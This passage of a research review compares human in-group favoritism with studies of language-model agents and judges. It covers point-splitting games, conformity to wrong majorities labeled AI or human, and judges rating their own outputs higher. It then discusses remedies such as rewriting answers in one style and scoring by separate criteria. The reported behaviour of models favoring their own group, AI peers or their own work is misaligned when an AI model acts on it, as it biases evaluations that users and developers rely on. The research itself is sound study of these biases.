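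Repayment can't be the whole explanation. Chen also showed agents a version of the self-favoring history that contained only their own past allocations, which gave them nothing to repay. Thirteen of the OpenAI models still favored their own group by at least 4.5 points. They seem to have continued the pattern in their own record. But repayment is plausible for GPT-6 Astra, whose favoritism was 0.23 when it saw only its own past and 4.96 when it saw only what others had done. Chen calls Astra "a pure conformist". But in a later experiment, the other group excluded and robbed Astra's group, and Astra changed how it treated peers it knew while still treating strangers from the two groups equally. This looks more like a response to individuals than conformity to a group norm.

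### Models that split evenly

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism when their histories came from real play. Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. According to Chen, this norm maintained itself because the agents started with even splits and then saw only those. With scripted histories, Astra and Sonnet could still learn to favor their own group.

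Under this explanation, the label also matters more than its small effect in the costly version suggests. No agent has a norm to copy in the first round, so something else must start the favoritism, and in most models the label is the obvious candidate. After the main comparison of models, Chen used the free version, where labels have their largest effect, for all ten rounds of play, so the agents could have copied a norm that the label created.

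Opus 5.5 behaved differently from every other model. It gave 3.23 points more to the other group after seeing its own group do so, and it rewarded a generous outsider. But when each group had favored itself, Opus favored its own by only 0.83 points. Conformity alone would have made it favor its own group more strongly, and so would repayment, because the members of its own group had been the generous ones. Chen suggests that Opus has a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. It may have learned a norm of fairness that overrides its group's example but still allows generosity to outsiders. The experiment doesn't show where this reluctance came from.

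These three models are much newer than most of those in Lee's and Lei's studies. Their results suggest that not all capable models respond strongly to a bare label. But Chen did not test the most capable Claude model, and the Claude results come from only eight societies per model and condition.

### Which human explanation fits

The models' label effect was far larger than the favoritism in Tajfel's experiments. The boys gave their own group an average of 13 or 14 points out of 23, which is a gap of about 1.3 to 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. The models' median gap in the free version was about 6. The most uneven split the boys could choose from the matrix was 18 to 5, but their average was well short of that limit.

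In Karp's experiment, people's favoritism disappeared once they could expect nothing in return. Agents in the version of Chen's experiment where giving was free were in much the same position, yet the label had its largest effect there. This is evidence against the idea that models respond to a label because they expect something in return. But the comparison is indirect, because Chen varied the cost of giving and not the chance of a return. A closer test would make giving free for every agent and vary whether recipients could later reward the giver.

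The results fit a learned norm better. When the prompt gives only two group labels and no reason to prefer either peer, a model may assume that favoring its own group is the expected answer. Once it can keep points or has seen how others behave, it has other grounds for choosing. The scripted histories support this, since favoritism followed whichever norm the agent had seen.

Social identity theory fits less well. If an agent needed its group to come out ahead, it should not start giving more to the other group because its own members did. The theory also predicts that members of a low-status group will try to join a better one when they can. Chen made 2,304 free offers to change groups in societies where one group was much richer than another. Agents running on eight of the fifteen models never accepted, and those on six others accepted at most 10% of the time. Most of the agents that explained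 their choice mentioned belonging, for example by saying that members of their group had returned their support.

Agents almost stopped favoring their own group after histories in which everyone had shared equally. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people extend a good opinion of themselves to their group, because an agent with a favorable self-image should still favor its group in that case.

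One prediction of the norm explanation failed. Chen expected that agents would give more to their group after one member won a prize and shared it with the others. The agents treated the winner differently but hardly changed how they treated other members. Chen suggests that agents learn a norm only from repeated behavior. Chen proposed this after seeing the result, but it fits the finding that the history effect grew over several rounds in many models.

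### Loyalty in the training text

If models follow a norm of loyalty, they could have learned it from human writing. The best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who compared the tone of models' sentences beginning with "We are" and "They are". In an earlier version of the study with 56 models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "We are" than for "They are". For example, if half of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 66% of the "We are" sentences would be. The odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher for "They are".

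Human-written sentences showed a similar pattern. In four collections of web text used to train models, "We are" sentences had 68% higher odds of being positive, and "They are" sentences had 69% higher odds of being negative. In a commentary on the study, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, Savcisens (2025) also considers the training text the likely source of the pattern in models.

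Hu and colleagues tested this by training small, older models from the GPT-2 and BLOOM families on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a sentence being positive were 86% higher if it began with "We are" than if it began with "They are". Afterward, they were 361% higher. The odds of a sentence being negative were 82% higher for "They are" than for "We are" before training, and 550% higher afterward. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on the same tweets without the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences. Its bias was about the same as before any training on tweets, or lower. This is good causal evidence that training text can create or strengthen the pattern.

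Post-training seems to weaken part of this pattern. Text from instruction-trained models was significantly less hostile toward "they" than text from base models of the same size, but it was not significantly less positive about "we".

Still, writing positively about "we" is different from giving one's own group more points. Much writing that begins with "We are" is self-promotion, and one of the models' sentences described "a group of talented young people". A model could learn to write like a company's website without learning to favor its own side. Lee attributes the agents' bias to human text, but the trust study left out base models because they couldn't reliably produce the required output format, so it can't show whether the bias came from the text or from post-training.

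### Models that have read about the experiments

Language models' training data also includes descriptions of Tajfel's experiments. A model that recognizes a minimal-group task might favor its group because it is reproducing the famous result. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued more generally in 2025 that researchers can't distinguish emergent behavior in models from leaked training data.

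Chen replies that a model reciting the theory would not favor the other group after watching its own group do so. This is convincing for the effect of history, since the textbook result is always favoritism toward one's own group. It is less convincing for the label effect, because the free version, which produced the most extreme favoritism, is closer to Tajfel's design than the costly one. Some summaries of Tajfel's experiment, such as the one in the Lumen Learning textbook, also make the boys look more extreme than they were. A model that had learned the result from such summaries might well exaggerate it.

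*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested how a model behaves when the prompt names the experiment. One task was based on Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which people hear others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the wrong answer when the prompt presented the task as routine, but went along with it 83.3% of the time when the prompt named Asch's experiment. So at least one model can produce a classic result mainly because the prompt identifies the study.

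The minimal-group version was harder to interpret because the model often refused to divide the points. With groups named after Klee and Kandinsky, it refused 14.4% of the time when the prompt did not name the experiment and 23.8% when it did. With invented groups assigned by a coin toss, naming the experiment instead reduced refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. Adding a one-sentence personality description also reduced refusals. When the prompt named the experiment and used the Klee and Kandinsky groups, the refusal rate fell from 23.8% to 2.5% if the model was described as agreeable and to 1.9% if it was described as disagreeable.

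When the model divided the points in the named version, it showed more favoritism with the painters' groups than with the invented ones. When it had no disagreeable personality, the gap was 21% to 25% of the total for the painters' groups and 13% to 15% for the invented ones. The model's memory of the original experiment could explain the difference, but so could its refusals. The remaining answers would make the model look more biased than it is if it refused mainly when it would have shared the points equally, or fairer if it refused mainly when it would have favored its group.

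## AI and human labels as group boundaries

Unlike the labels "blue" and "green", which give a model no information about the agents that carry them, "AI" and "human" have many associations from the training text, and "AI" is true of the model itself. If models treat AI systems as their own group, these labels should have the same two effects as the colors, increasing a model's trust in agents labeled "AI" and reducing its trust in agents labeled "human".

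### Following a wrong majority

Soffer and colleagues tested AI and human labels in the same experiment as the blue and green ones. They adapted Asch's conformity studies to nine sets of multiple-choice questions, including school science, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's own task, with rows of equals signs in place of the lines. They used 12 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2024 or early 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

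Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new session, along with the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched to that answer. In the condition with AI and human labels, the prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were AI assistants like it, while others were human. Another condition divided the participants into the model's own family and GPT models.

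| Who gave the wrong answer | Models, answering at once | Models, reasoning first | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers without labels | 13.3% | 6.7% | 32% |
| Own color (for people, own group) | 16.4% | 8.0% | 58% |
| Other color (for people, other group) | 4.2% | 4.8% | 8% |
| Own model family | 16.4% | 8.1% | – |
| GPT models | 6.9% | 4.7% | – |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% | – |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% | – |

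When the models answered immediately, the AI label raised conformity significantly compared with unlabeled peers. The human label lowered it slightly, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.30). The models therefore gave extra weight to AI peers without clearly discounting humans. With colors, most of the effect came from discounting the other group, since a green majority persuaded blue models less than a third as often as an unlabeled majority did. Soffer and colleagues describe the favoritism toward AI peers as the strongest they found, but it exceeds the favoritism toward a shared color by only one point. The total gap between the AI and human labels is about 6 points, compared with about 12 between the two colors.

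The human figures, which look far more extreme, are a poor basis for comparison. The 32% comes from Asch's 1951 study, and *The power of social influence* gives an average of 25% for 44 replications of Asch's design. The 58% and 8% come from *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990), for people who answered in public. When people answered privately, their own group influenced them less and the other group influenced them more. The models were closer to that private condition, because their scripted peers never saw the models' answers.

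The gap also varies between studies. In *Peer influence*, Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey (2013) found that people's judgments matched an in-group member's on 67.8% of trials and an out-group member's on 65.4%, although these figures include trials on which they would have agreed anyway. It is too early to conclude that group labels affect models less than they affect people.

People and models may also conform for different reasons. *The line between conformity and resistance* (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014) reports that some of Asch's participants conformed to avoid looking foolish, while others decided that so many people could not be wrong. A model has no audience to worry about, but it can treat seven matching answers as evidence. Consistent with this, models tended to conform most on the tasks that other models found hardest.

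### Shared membership or reputation

Blue models seem to follow blue peers because they share a label, since Soffer's team got nearly the same results after swapping the colors. To avoid role-playing, the researchers made no such swap with the AI and human labels, and the prompt always identified the model as an AI. The model might therefore find an AI peer more persuasive because it expects AI systems to do well on such questions, rather than because it is an AI too.

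In another test, the prompt described the peers as "safety-aligned" but did not label the model either way, and conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6%. When the prompt described the peers as unaligned, conformity fell to 6.2%. These labels changed how credible the peers seemed without putting the model in either group.

The effect of an AI label also depends on the task. In *The human-authorship halo*, labeling a literary passage as AI-written made models less likely to choose it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judge models preferred answers labeled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's, and ranked those of unknown origin last. A reversal between science and literature would be easier to explain by AI's reputation in each subject than by loyalty to machines, which should not change with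 the subject.

To test whether models give more weight to AI peers because of shared membership or reputation, researchers could tell some models that they are human participants. Those models should give more weight to human peers if membership matters, but still to AI peers if reputation matters.

### A correct answer from the other side

In Asch's 1951 study, one ally (a peer who gave the correct answer) reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the models Soffer tested, one unlabeled ally did not significantly change conformity on average, which was 14.1% with the ally present. When the peers had labels, the effect depended on whether the ally was labeled human or AI.

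| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally with the majority's label | Ally with the other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own color | 16.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| Other color | 4.2% | 5.4% | 2.2% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 12.5% | 10.2% |

When a single human gave the correct answer, the models became somewhat more likely to accept the AI majority's wrong answer. This effect of an out-group ally was significant on average across the three kinds of label and smallest for AI and human labels.

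The discount on the other color could explain why a correct ally can backfire. If a blue model tends to avoid whatever green peers answer, a lone green ally who answers correctly will push it away from the right option, just as a green majority that answers incorrectly will push it away from the wrong one. Models discounted human majorities much less than green ones, so if this explanation is right, a human ally should do less damage than a green one, and the table shows that it does.

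Most of these effects shrank or disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering. Conformity to unlabeled peers halved, and conformity to a majority labeled as AI or human did not differ significantly from that level. Conformity to an AI majority was 6.9% with a correct human ally and 8.1% without one. Small color effects remained significant. Reasoning probably helps because the models can work out the answers to these questions, and had already done so alone. The labels may still matter, though, since written reasoning often omits the cues that influenced an answer, as Soffer and colleagues point out.

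### Dividing points with humans

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) tested the same boundary with a version of Tajfel's task. The study put 64 agents into two groups and had them divide points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a matrix. Every gain for one recipient meant a loss for the other, and the size of that loss varied across three types of matrix. As a baseline, the agents also divided points between two members of the same group, where they could not favor one group over the other.

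When both groups consisted of agents, the agents shifted their choices toward their own group in all three types of matrix. The shift disappeared when the prompt described the other group as entirely human. Agents then chose columns near the middle, much as they did for two members of the same group.

Wang and colleagues explain this with two processes. In their view, models absorb a habit of favoring one's own group from human writing, but they also learn a norm about how to treat humans, which overrides the habit when an agent recognizes that the other side is human. The agents didn't give the humans more than they gave their own group, so the norm would have to be fairness rather than deference.

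The experiment doesn't isolate such a norm, however. Mentioning humans may make the task look like a test of ethics, or the model may not treat "humans" as a rival team as it does a second group of agents. A small bias may also remain, because the lack of a significant shift doesn't show that the shift was zero. The agents also lost nothing by giving, so, as in Chen's free version, they may partly have been playing a role that the mention of humans interrupted.

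This result can be reconciled with Soffer's, where AI peers had more influence than humans. A norm of fairness calls for equal shares of points but doesn't require anyone to accept a wrong answer, so a model could follow it when dividing points and still give more weight to AI systems' answers.

### Labels that don't match the model

If models have a lasting attachment to their own kind, it should survive a false label. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. In one game, the agents had to agree on a leader, and in the other, they repeatedly had to agree on whom to remove until only a few were left. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two peers.

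The researchers built a network in which two agents were linked more strongly the more often one adopted a vote that the other had sent it. They looked for clusters in this network and measured how well the clusters matched the agents' labels, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means a perfect match. Without labels, the match with the agents' true families was at most 0.08 in any version of the two games, compared with 0.24 to 0.76 with true labels.

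The agents grouped by the labels they were given in the prompt, even when those labels were false. When the researchers shuffled the family names in the removal game with 12 agents and equal families, the clusters matched the false names at 0.58 and the true families at 0.03. When they replaced the names with shuffled colors, the clusters matched the colors at 0.75 and the true families at −0.01, so in this game a color worked at least as well as a real name.

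To compare ease with membership directly, Del Giudice and colleagues also calculated how probable its peers' messages were under each agent's model. Messages from the same true family were slightly more probable regardless of their labels, but this advantage didn't produce clusters when the agents had no labels, so predictable text was not enough to create a group in this setting. The probability an agent gave to a peer's vote, however, varied with the visible label. The advantage in message probability was small, at most 0.07 per character in log probability, or roughly 0.28 for a four-character token. Awuni's team found a difference of 0.69 per token between a judge's own family and others, so a larger advantage might have had more effect.

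Agents may cluster by label to coordinate rather than out of favoritism. They must agree on someone to remove, and a visible label can narrow down the candidates. Del Giudice and colleagues found that coordination terms were more frequent under shuffled labels than under true ones. But if the labels served only to help agents agree, they worked badly, since groups succeeded in 81% of games with true labels and 96% without labels.

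### Labels for the model itself

Chae and colleagues removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story ideas from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then judged one another's sets. A simple classifier could still identify which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the judges did not prefer their own sets overall once the researchers controlled for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

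Then the researchers added labels. They paired sets that a judge had scored about equally without labels, one its own and one another model's, and described each as "your own selection" in some trials and as the work of "another language model" in others. They fitted this equation to the scores:

score = baseline + L × label + A × true source + I × (label × true source)

On a seven-point scale, the effect of the label "your own selection" (L) was 0.43 points, while the effect of the judge really having made the selection (A) was 0.02 points and not significant. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges scored sets higher when they were labeled as their own and lower when they were labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reliably showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease.

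The effect appeared even though the researchers set the models' reasoning effort to high wherever they could. Soffer's reasoning result may therefore not apply fully here, because a story idea has no correct answer for a model to work out. The "own" label may also have carried information, since a judge that learns it chose a set as the most useful material for a story has some reason to expect to like it. But in a second test with research proposals, the label raised scores for novelty and excitement and lowered them for feasibility, so the judges weren't simply inflating every score for work they took to be their own.

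Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, changed the model's identity instead of the author's. They gave models positive and negative words, such as "peace" and "terrible", and asked them to write one of two AI names next to each. In their companies' web interfaces, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favored their own names. GPT-4o lost this preference in the programming interface, where it had no hidden instructions stating its identity. The researchers then added one line that gave the model either its true identity or a rival's.

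| Model and rival | No identity given | True identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Claude | 51.3% | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 52.7% | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | not reported | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | not reported | 98.9% | 55.6% |

The figures are the average share of words that favored the model's real name, so 50% means no preference. The assigned identity also affected advice. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it rated a medical chatbot built on GPT as safer than one built on Gemini (4.77 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale). When the prompt told it that it was Gemini, it rated the Gemini chatbot as safer (5.12 against 4.57).

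Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral and unbiased reduced the preference only slightly. This is weak evidence, since the instruction left the assigned identity in place. A test with no identity in the prompt is more convincing, because the models still paired words such as "me" and "myself" with the positive words. They seem to have a general association between the self and good things, which they could have learned from human writing, and the prompt determines who the self refers to.

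### Whether a model has its own group

These results suggest that models tend to favor their own group, but that the prompt mostly determines which group that is. The label studies also don't show that models favor machines in general. Chae's judges marked down "another language model", and Lehr's models preferred themselves to other AI systems.

The groups people identify with also depend on the situation. In *Social Influence and Group Identity*, Spears (2021) describes an experiment by Lea and colleagues with groups made up of a British man and woman and a Dutch man and woman. The groups divided by nationality when discussing British food and by gender when discussing sports on television. But these people were switching between groups they already belonged to, whereas one line in a prompt made Lehr's models favor a rival, or even an invented model called Kingo.

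A model that identifies itself more consistently might be harder to move into another group with a false label. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both said they were Claude 2.0 when asked a question that assumed they were Claude. The newer models Del Giudice tested still grouped by false labels, but they were fairly small, and the most capable models of 2026 may behave differently.

### Why humans are not an ordinary out-group

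Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models did not clearly discount human answers. Post-training rewards models for taking human input seriously, which may keep them from discounting answers from human peers. Or the models may already assume that unlabeled "participants" in a study are human, in which case adding the human label changes little.

Deference alone can't explain the results, because a model that had only learned to agree with people should follow human majorities most, but these models followed AI majorities more. The second explanation fits Soffer's experiment but not Wang's, where agents stopped favoring their own group without any comparison with unlabeled recipients. A norm specific to humans could explain both experiments, if it prevents a model from treating people worse than others but doesn't require it to prefer them.

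Such a norm could also come from the training text. Spears notes that people can include themselves in the group "human" as well as in narrower groups such as a nationality. A model that learned from human writing would therefore have little reason to treat humans as outsiders. Testing whether base models discount human answers would help show whether the norm comes from the text or from post-training.

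## Remedies for the preference for easy text

A remedy for the preference for easy text can act on the difference in ease itself, on how readers register it, or on how they then turn it into a judgment. For example, typing up handwritten essays makes them equally easy to read before anyone grades them. Another remedy is to leave the essays as they are and warn graders to allow for the handwriting.

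Having essays typed keeps handwriting from affecting grades even if the grader doesn't know about the effect, while a grader who tries to discount handwriting has to judge how much it has already changed the grade. Song's team found little sign that models draw on their own probabilities when they judge sentences, so changing the text should help a judge model more than warning it does. Most of the evidence fits this prediction, but a model can follow some warnings with less self-knowledge than they seem to require.

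### Telling people where the ease comes from

If people mistake ease for liking, they should stop when they learn what made something easy. Chenier (2010), in *On the Cognitive Origins of Aesthetic Pleasure*, reviews two 1994 experiments by Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino that tested this. The two researchers showed people a set of items, then asked them to rate those items along with new ones. Before the ratings, they told some people that all the items had been shown earlier, others that all the items were new, and the rest nothing.

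In the first experiment, the items flashed by too quickly for people to notice them. People who heard that everything was old gave lower ratings to both old and new items, perhaps because they took this as a hint that the items were boring. The second experiment used visible items and gave a clearer result. Ratings of new items did not depend on what people heard. Ratings of old items were lowest among people who believed they had seen all the items before, and these people no longer preferred the old items.

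In a similar 1994 experiment by Angela Lee, the preference for old patterns was again weaker in people who believed they had seen everything, but only because they liked the new patterns slightly more. Chenier then tried to change people's beliefs without telling them anything. Forty students looked at sets of dot patterns and rated six patterns after each set. For half the students, five of the six were old, and for the other half, five were new. Both groups gave the key familiar pattern an average of 5.88 out of 9. Students who rated mostly old patterns gave the unfamiliar one 5.59 and the others gave it 5.08, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

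Neither result shows people discounting ease. But Chenier didn't check what the students believed, and they had never seen the "familiar" pattern, which was the one the others in its set were derived from. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the remedy, and it remains unclear whether knowing the source of ease helps people discount it when judging how much they like something.

### Grading handwritten essays

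A teacher grading essays is the closest human case to a judge model. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined nine comparisons in which teachers or trainee teachers scored more and less legible versions of the same essay, or in one case essays of similar quality. The less legible versions scored 0.76 standard deviations lower. The gap was 1.03 for schoolchildren's essays, enough to move an average paper to about the 15th percentile, and 0.39 for college students' essays.

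Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, explain the bias toward neat handwriting as misattribution. The ease of reading it feels like a good sign, and graders attribute that feeling to the essay or its author. Graders might instead be guessing something about the writer from the handwriting, such as gender. Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments*, tested this with 132 students, showing each essay in neat handwriting to some and in messier handwriting to others. The bias appeared in both experiments, and guesses about gender did not explain it.

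Graders can partly correct for their preference for easy text. *On Writing Legibly* (2010), an earlier paper by Greifeneder's group, found the bias in three experiments and found that people can control it. According to Reber and Greifeneder, grades became less biased when graders could easily see that ease of reading might affect their grading. Similarly, listeners who had been doubting speakers with foreign accents corrected for this once they became aware that accents are hard to understand. But people asked to ignore the size of the type failed to do so. Reber and Greifeneder suggest that explaining how a feature biases judgment may help, whereas simply asking people to ignore it may not. They offer this as one way to reconcile the findings, not as an experimental result.

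Graders can correct for bad handwriting more easily than a judge model can correct for predictable style. Graders can see that the handwriting is bad and know it has nothing to do with the argument. In a typed answer, the style is part of the text, and nothing on the page marks it as predictable.

There is little evidence on whether instructions reduce these biases in models. Zhou's team told judges to ignore which language an answer was in, and most still favored English. Lehr's team told models to be neutral, and their preference for their own names barely changed. Both teams only asked the models to disregard something, and that kind of instruction also failed with type size. A fairer test would be to explain to half the judges that models tend to overrate prose in the usual style of language models, then compare their choices with those of the other half. Current models can often recognize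 machine prose when asked, so this warning would give them something to look for without requiring them to sense how predictable the text was.

### Warnings about repetition

Warnings against the illusory truth effect work best before people read the statements. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, showed 220 students 36 trivia claims, after warning about half the students that half the claims were false. Three to six days later, all the students rated the same claims and 36 new ones. Across the study's three experiments, the truth effect was more than twice as large in people who had received no warning. A warning given only at the later test made no detectable difference. Jalbert and colleagues expected this, because asking whether a claim is true already implies that it might not be.

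This suggests that the early warning changed how people read the claims. They may have read more skeptically and so had no feeling of familiarity to discount later. People don't need to know how ease affects them for this kind of warning to work.

A warning at the later stage can work if it is specific. In two experiments in *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) told people about the truth effect and asked them to prevent it. In the first, they also told people to do this by considering whether each statement had already appeared in the experiment. According to Jalbert and colleagues, the detailed explanation with instructions reduced the effect, but more general warnings did not. Nadarevic and Ziegler add in *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets* that earlier warnings had reduced the effect without eliminating it.

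The instruction may help because it replaces a question about a feeling with a question about a fact. People answer the factual question from memory, which is unreliable, but a model can answer it by searching its prompt if the earlier statement is still there. The models in Bouleimen's simulated social media feeds could therefore have followed such an instruction without access to their own probabilities. The instruction would not help with statements repeated many times in a model's training data, because the model has no record of those repetitions to search.

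The timing of a warning could matter for a model too, though for a different reason. A standard language model processes text in order, so its processing of a passage can depend only on that passage and the text before it. A warning can therefore change how the model processes a product listing only if it comes before the listing. A later warning can still change how the model uses the result. Researchers could test the effect of timing by placing the same warning before the listing in some trials and after it in others.

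### Judging accuracy at first reading

Another remedy is to have people judge whether a statement is true when they first read it. In the 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne's team, the truth effect was d = 0.45 in experiments that included this judgment and 0.62 in those that did not. The experiments differed in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive. The gap also means the usual estimate of the effect is probably too low for everyday life, since Jalbert and colleagues count such judgments in 51 of the 70 results behind it.

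Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh found in 2020 that judging whether a claim is true at first reading may protect people only against false claims they know enough to reject. A person who has no idea whether cactuses can reproduce without fertilization gains little by considering the question.

Asking for accuracy only at the final judgment seems to do less. Jalbert and colleagues cite experiments in which stressing accuracy reduced the effect of easy-to-read print but did less to reduce the effect of repetition. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) cite others in which the truth effect persisted despite payment for correct answers and advice from reliable sources, so carelessness alone doesn't explain it.

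An early judgment can help a model without memory between prompts only if a written record carries it forward, as the first ratings did in Griffin's experiment. The remedy for such a model is to check a claim once and keep the verdict next to it. The model doesn't need self-knowledge for this, but it must know enough to judge the claim correctly, as Brashier's participants did.

### Making the texts equally easy

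Typing every essay removes differences in legibility but can introduce another bias. In seven comparisons that Graham and colleagues combined, typed copies scored 0.48 standard deviations lower than the handwritten originals, although the typists kept all the errors. One earlier report suggested that scorers expect typed work to be polished and sympathize more with writers whose handwriting they have to decipher. The penalty for typing should affect all students alike if every essay is typed, but typing only some essays would put the students who wrote them at a disadvantage.

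The counterpart for a judge model is to rewrite both answers in one style. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had DeepSeek-V3 do this for pairs of answers to 500 prompts, using either an "attractive" style or a humorous one. They measured self-preference against the verdicts of other models:

bias = judge's win rate for its own answers − other models' win rate for the same answers

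| Judge | Style of the rewrites | Bias before, in points | Bias after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |

The rewriting did not require warning the judges about their preferences, or the judges recognizing them. Still, some of the changes were small. For Qwen2.5 72B, a drop of 0.8 points is four answers out of 500. Some bias remained in every case. Chen and colleagues think it may come from the content of the answers, but traces of the original wording could also have survived the rewriting.

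The result doesn't show that ease was the cause. Rewriting makes two answers more similar in predictability, but it also disguises who wrote them, so it should reduce a bias based on recognition too. Measuring each answer's perplexity under the judge before and after the rewrite would help separate the two explanations.

In another test, the same researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on one shared set of example conversations. Their self-preference was 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers post-trained on different data. Shared training makes the models' answers more alike, and probably their preferences too, but it would not help a human writer whose text both models rate lower.

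All of these answers came from models. Rewriting a human text and a machine text in one style would turn both into machine prose, which is acceptable if the judge only needs the facts but defeats the purpose if it is assessing the writing. A shopping assistant could more simply reduce every listing to a bare list of features, as Laurito's team did with the human ones, and choose between the lists. That would remove most of the style and sales talk, but the model making the lists would have to avoid omitting features from listings that are harder for it to read.

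### Scoring by separate dimensions

An overall impression can affect every part of a judgment, so evaluators often score work on separate criteria. This remedy acts on the last step, when the reader turns a feeling of ease into a judgment. Asking "Which answer is more accurate?" leaves less room for a general liking to influence the choice than asking "Which answer is better?"

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested this on models. They collected answers to 100 prompts from 20 models and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them. They then kept pairs whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders:

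bias = P(judge picks its own answer both times) − P(judge picks a given answer by another model both times)

The second term comes from pairs in which the judge wrote neither answer. For four judges with a strong preference for their own answers, the researchers replaced the usual judgment with five forced choices, on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three of the five choices won overall.

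Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones. But much of that average comes from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. For the other three, it fell by only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. It is also unclear what the new method replaced. Yang and colleagues say the old method scored each answer separately, but the starting figures match those from their earlier test, in which judges made a single choice between two answers.

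A majority vote can make a bias worse. If a judge has a 60% chance of favoring its own answer on each of five dimensions, and the choices are independent, it will favor its own answer overall 68% of the time. Splitting the judgment into narrower questions therefore helps only if the questions weaken the bias by more than the vote strengthens it. Checking each answer against concrete requirements avoids the vote between dimensions, and Pombal's team found less self-preference with this method than with direct comparisons.

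Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict did not reliably reduce its bias, which sometimes rose slightly. Hard-to-read fonts similarly failed to improve people's reasoning. More thought helps when there is a right answer to find, as in Soffer's conformity experiments, but a judge choosing between two equally good answers may only find more reasons for the one it already prefers.

### Correcting for likelihood

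Users of an AI judge could measure how predictable each text is to the judge and adjust the scores themselves, as Wang's team did for search systems. The judge then wouldn't have to correct for predictability itself. But the method requires the judge's probabilities, which companies often don't release. Researchers could substitute an open model's probabilities, which might work fairly well if judges have similar preferences, as Żatuchin's grids suggest.

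Deciding how much to correct is harder, and Wang's team often overcorrected. Reber and Greifeneder note that people have the same difficulty, so those who try to correct may do too little or too much.

### When ease is a good sign

Some qualities that make text easy to process deserve credit. A grader can ignore handwriting because it is unrelated to the quality of an argument. But a coherent explanation is easier to follow than a muddled one, and a model that has learned a fact often assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. A correction that removes every link between predictability and scores will also remove deserved credit for coherence and correctness.

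Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, and the more predictable one is right in 60% of pairs. A perfect judge will choose the predictable answer 60% of the time. If a biased judge chooses it 75% of the time, a correction should lower that figure by 15 points. A correction that lowers it to 50% makes the judge reject the right answer in at least 10% of pairs because that answer is predictable.

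The right amount of correction also differs between judges. Nine of the 20 models in Yang and colleagues' study chose their own answers less often than comparable answers by others. Four of the nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, were strongly biased against their own answers even though they were good at telling better answers from worse ones. Telling those judges to be wary of their own style would probably make them less fair. Users would do better to measure a judge's bias on questions with known answers before setting the correction for that judge.

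## Remedies for group favoritism

Psychologists have tested hundreds of ways to reduce prejudice, and the most reliable experiments usually find small effects. A remedy that barely works on people could still work on a language model, because whoever writes the prompt controls the model's input.

### How well remedies work in people

Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Prejudice Reduction*, reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 and found an average effect of d = 0.36, which would raise a person's feelings toward another group by about 8 points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). But the average was 0.61 in the smallest studies, where at most 25 people received the remedy, and 0.19, or about 4 points, in studies where 78 or more did.

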